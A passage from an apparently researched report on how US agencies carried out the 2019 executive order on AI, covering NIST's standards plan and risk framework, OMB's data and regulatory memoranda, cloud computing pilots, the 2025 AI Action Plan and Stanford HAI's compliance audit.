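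In October 2023, NSF announced $10.9m for research on safe learning-enabled systems, partly funded by the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. This was about a third of 1% of federal AI research funding in FY2023. It is at best a lower bound on safety spending, since DARPA and other agencies also funded relevant work, and not all of the NSF projects concerned alignment.

### The 2025 action plan and the 2026 budgets

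The second Trump administration returned to trustworthy-AI research in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, names Kratsios as one of the Action Plan's three authors. The plan proposed that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability, robustness and AI control, together with NSF and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. AI control means keeping a system within limits that people set even if its goals are wrong, which is closer to alignment than anything in the 2019 portfolio. *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, listed interpretability and safety standards among the ways the plan sought to secure American leadership.

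The action plan is only advisory, and it has much the same weakness as the order. Stanford HAI's *Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025) counted 103 recommended actions, none with a timeline, and found it unclear whether any would receive new money. It concluded that the interpretability and robustness programmes "face an uncertain future".

Since then, the FY2026 budget request has proposed a deep cut to AI research at NSF, one of the three partners in the proposed programme, and the FY2027 request would also reduce non-defence research. DARPA's budget is separate from these cuts, so the interpretability work could still go ahead with military funding.

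## The standards plan, open data and computing power

The order's effect on research funding is hard to isolate, but it is easier to check whether the documents it required were issued on time, because most had a due date. NIST issued its standards plan a day early. OMB and the Select Committee missed their deadlines by two months to more than a year.

| Duty | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
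| NIST: standards plan | 10 August 2019 | Issued 9 August 2019 |
| OMB: public request for data suggestions | 12 May 2019 | Published 10 July 2019 |
| OMB: guidance on data inventories | 11 June 2019 | No confirmed final version by late 2022 |
| Select Committee: cloud computing report | 10 August 2019 | Issued 17 November 2020 |
| OMB: memorandum on regulating AI | 10 August 2019 | Issued 17 November 2020 |
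| Agencies: plans for following the memorandum | May 2021 | 5 of 41 had published one by late 2022 |

### The NIST plan

NIST had six months to write the plan. It asked for public input on 1 May 2019, held a workshop on 30 May and released a draft on 2 July. More than 40 organisations from industry, academia and government commented on the draft, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*.

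The finished plan, NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), covers nine areas for standards: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness. Approved standards already existed in every area except trustworthiness, where standards bodies had only begun work. NIST used the term to cover accuracy, explainability, resilience, safety, reliability, objectivity, and security.

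The other eight areas were less settled than this count suggests, because many of the existing standards came from older technology. For risk management, NIST's example was a standard on information security. NIST judged that safety, risk management, explainability and security were still at a formative stage and needed research before anyone could write good standards for them. A standard that comes too early may not fit the technology and can hold back better designs, while one that comes too late has to compete with products that already dominate the market.

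The order also asked NIST to identify the standards bodies that agencies should join. NIST listed the bodies working on AI but deliberately did not rank them by priority, leaving each agency to choose according to its needs. This was reasonable because new standards projects kept appearing, but it meant that even this plan, which was delivered on time, only partly met one of the order's requests.

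NIST made four recommendations to the government:

- coordinate agencies' work on AI standards, with one official in charge
- fund research on how to build trustworthiness into standards and tests
- work more closely with companies and universities
- promote American priorities for standards abroad

In its research recommendation, NIST called for metrics and datasets to measure whether a system is reliable and robust, and for studies of how to monitor and reduce risks. It suggested that the Commerce Department, NSF and other research funders take the lead. None of the four recommendations came with a budget, so agencies would have to pay for the work from existing funds.

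Congress later asked for a progress report. NIST's *A Report to Congress*, dated March 2022 and about eight months late, describes some results. The government had a standards coordinator, Elham Tabassi of NIST, and, from April 2021, an interagency working group. NIST had begun research on explainability, bias, security, evaluation and users' trust in AI. It chose those topics partly to meet its statutory duties, so the research can't be attributed entirely to the plan.

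Much less had changed outside NIST. The coordinator sent agencies a questionnaire, and their answers indicated that few participated directly in AI standards work. Some thought doing more would be valuable but lacked the resources.

### Where the risk framework came from

NIST's best-known work on trustworthy AI is its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a guide to finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The order had asked NIST for a plan on trustworthy AI, but neither the order nor the plan told NIST to write the framework.

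In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress required a voluntary framework with methods for developing trustworthy AI, assessing it and mitigating its risks, as NIST told lawmakers in 2022. The Act also listed more aspects of trustworthiness than the 2019 plan did.

The plan helped prepare for the AI risk framework by calling for research towards standards for managing risk. A House committee praised the plan in 2020 and encouraged NIST to carry out its recommendations. By then NIST had also spent a year collecting views on what trustworthy AI involved. But NIST would have been the obvious agency to write the framework anyway, because it had published a widely used cybersecurity framework in 2014. The Act required NIST to write the AI framework, and the order probably made it somewhat better or quicker to write.

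The framework is voluntary, and *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) calls it "helpful guidance". The second Trump administration kept the framework, but its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

### Data

OMB's public request for suggestions about federal data drew only 28 comments. Privacy came out as the largest barrier to wider use of the data.

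In TechTarget's *Trump's AI executive order glosses over data privacy, funding* (2019), Dustin Hillard of the security company eSentire warned that algorithms might one day identify people in anonymised data that had seemed safe to publish. OMB now calls a closely related problem the "mosaic effect". For instance, a hospital dataset without names may be harmless until someone combines it with a public list of addresses and birth dates. Agencies therefore have to consider what data is already public before they release their own.

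The order set a deadline of June 2019 for OMB to update its guidance on inventories, the catalogues of agencies' datasets. In late 2022 there was still no confirmed final version. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, OMB issued a memorandum that covers much of the same material. If it counts as the guidance the order required, it was five and a half years late.

OMB's *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025) requires agencies to list all their data assets, except those in national security systems, and to describe the variables in each. Agencies must add new assets within 90 days. OMB mentions AI innovation as one of the purposes.

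However, OMB wrote the memorandum to carry out the OPEN Government Data Act, which Trump had signed four weeks before the order. That law required agencies to inventory their data, so this part of the order largely repeated a duty they were about to have anyway.

The Congressional Research Service called the memorandum "long-awaited" in *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance* (2025). MeriTalk reported that GAO attributed the delay to the pandemic and the change of administration. Those events reasonably explain the delay in 2020 and 2021, but both came after June 2019.

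The law also covers independent regulators, which the order does not. In August 2025, one of them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), published its *Open Data Plan* to meet the new requirements. *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire Data Management* (Hannemann, 2026) describes how a programme that manages wildfire data across several agencies would apply the memorandum.

The inventories have two drawbacks for AI researchers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the federal catalogue holds no data itself and includes datasets that agencies may never release, so a listed dataset may not be available to use. The memorandum also covers only data with some structure. A database of digital images qualifies, but an unorganized collection of documents, the kind of text language models learn from, may not.

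### Supercomputers and the cloud

The order directed six departments and agencies to favour AI work on their high-performance computers. It is unclear whether this moved any machine time to AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support AI R&D* (2022) is presented in its opening note as a report on this directive, but the rest is almost entirely about commercial cloud computing (renting computers over the internet from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft). It gives no figures for time on supercomputers.

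The Select Committee's advice on cloud computing was published 15 months late, as the National Science and Technology Council's *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* (2020). It recommended that agencies run pilot projects and that task forces work on three problems: training researchers to use the cloud, simplifying logins, and making AI software run on any company's system. The task forces were due within 90 days, by which time Biden would be President. In its 2022 follow-up, the Council described three meetings between cloud companies and about ten agencies, but no task forces.

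The pilots did take place, but the Council gave the order too much credit by describing them as a response to it. In 2018, the year before the order, NSF had invited bids for what became CloudBank, a service that gives academics access to several commercial clouds.

Agencies reported some benefits from the cloud. The Air Force Research Laboratory used it to train AI models on advanced chips that were very hard to buy. The US Geological Survey supported 29 uses of AI in its programme's first year, and four went into regular operation, including a system that recognises bat species from sound recordings. NIH put 36.4 petabytes (36.4 million gigabytes) of genetic sequence data on two commercial clouds, and the weather agency NOAA put 10 petabytes of environmental data on three. Cloud access was arguably more useful to researchers who wanted federal data than a better inventory, because they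 could analyse the data without downloading it.

The difficulties were mostly about money and staff. Costs varied between projects, which made budgeting hard, and a researcher who chose the wrong settings could use up an entire allowance by accident. Some programme offices had too few people to open accounts promptly. Most federal employees knew little about cloud computing, so they struggled to advise outside researchers.

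The order is also loosely connected to the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers who can't afford their own. In 2020 the National Science and Technology Council wrote that the order's cloud pilots could help show whether a "National Research Cloud", an idea that two Stanford academics had promoted, was feasible. Two years later the Council expected lessons from the pilots to inform the Research Resource. Congress, rather than the order, started the project by setting up a task force in the 2020 Act to plan it, and NSF opened a pilot version in January 2024.

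### The regulatory memorandum

OMB published a draft of its memorandum on regulating AI in January 2020, five months after the final version was due. It issued the final version on the same day as the cloud report, two weeks after Trump lost the presidential election. The memorandum listed ten principles for agencies to weigh before regulating AI, including public trust, fairness, safety, and a comparison of costs and benefits. OMB also told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hamper innovation.

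Agencies' plans for following the memorandum, which were supposed to describe how each agency would approach regulating AI, were due in May 2021, so Biden's officials had to collect plans for a Trump policy. Lawrence and colleagues identified 41 agencies that probably had to produce a plan and found that 36 of them, or 88%, had published nothing by late 2022. Some of the 36 may have sent OMB a plan without publishing it. Others may have decided that they had no AI to regulate, but the public cannot tell which agencies decided this and which neglected the requirement.

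Agencies complied far more often with a similar demand in 2024, when Biden's OMB required plans for governing their own use of AI. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86% of large agencies had complied by October 2024, compared with 12% for the plans under the 2019 order.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the later one covers only large agencies and includes written statements that an agency does not use AI. Even so, all 24 of the main departments and agencies posted a plan within weeks of the deadline. Biden's OMB had also made every agency appoint a chief AI officer, which made one official responsible for the work. The poor response to the 2019 order was therefore avoidable.

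### Stanford's audit

Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022) is the most thorough check on the order, and the same three researchers later turned it into their 2023 conference paper. They examined the order together with a 2020 order on the government's own use of AI and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They split the three texts into 45 requirements, mostly by looking for phrases such as "shall publish" and "shall consider". In October and November 2022 they searched public sources for evidence that each requirement had been carried out.

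| Status of the 2019 order's requirements | Number |
|---|---|
| Verified as implemented | 9 |
| Unknown | 13 |
| Not implemented | 1 |
| Total | 23 |

The researchers could thus verify 39% of the order's requirements, about the same share as for all three texts together.

Agencies may have met requirements that the audit lists as "unknown." The researchers used only public material, and they acknowledge that they may have missed work that agencies never disclosed. Much of what the order asked for would leave little public trace, such as spending estimates that nobody has to publish and duties only to consider something. The audit therefore does not show that agencies ignored most of the order.

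However, the researchers argue that their results still show a good deal about transparency, and that missed deadlines are especially informative. This is a fair point, since the order lists public trust among its aims. Ordinary citizens had little chance of finding out what had happened to 13 requirements if specialists at Stanford could not.

Lawrence and colleagues blame a shortage of expertise and staff, and a lack of committed leadership. They cite an estimate that fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. Vague instructions added to the problem, because agencies sometimes could not tell whether a requirement applied to them. They want Congress to pay for more technical staff, and senior officials to treat such plans as more than a formality. They also want future orders to state which agencies and kinds of AI they cover, and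 how to interpret an agency's silence.

The audit recorded what was missing but did not test why, so this diagnosis is partly an inference. It fits what agencies told NIST's coordinator about limited resources and the need for senior leadership.

Scarce resources are a weaker explanation for OMB's delays. OMB was two months late in inviting the public to suggest datasets, a task that requires very little money and no machine learning PhDs. The order was probably one of many demands on OMB's staff. NIST had an easier task in some ways, since it routinely consults industry about standards and could finish the plan without waiting for other agencies to act.
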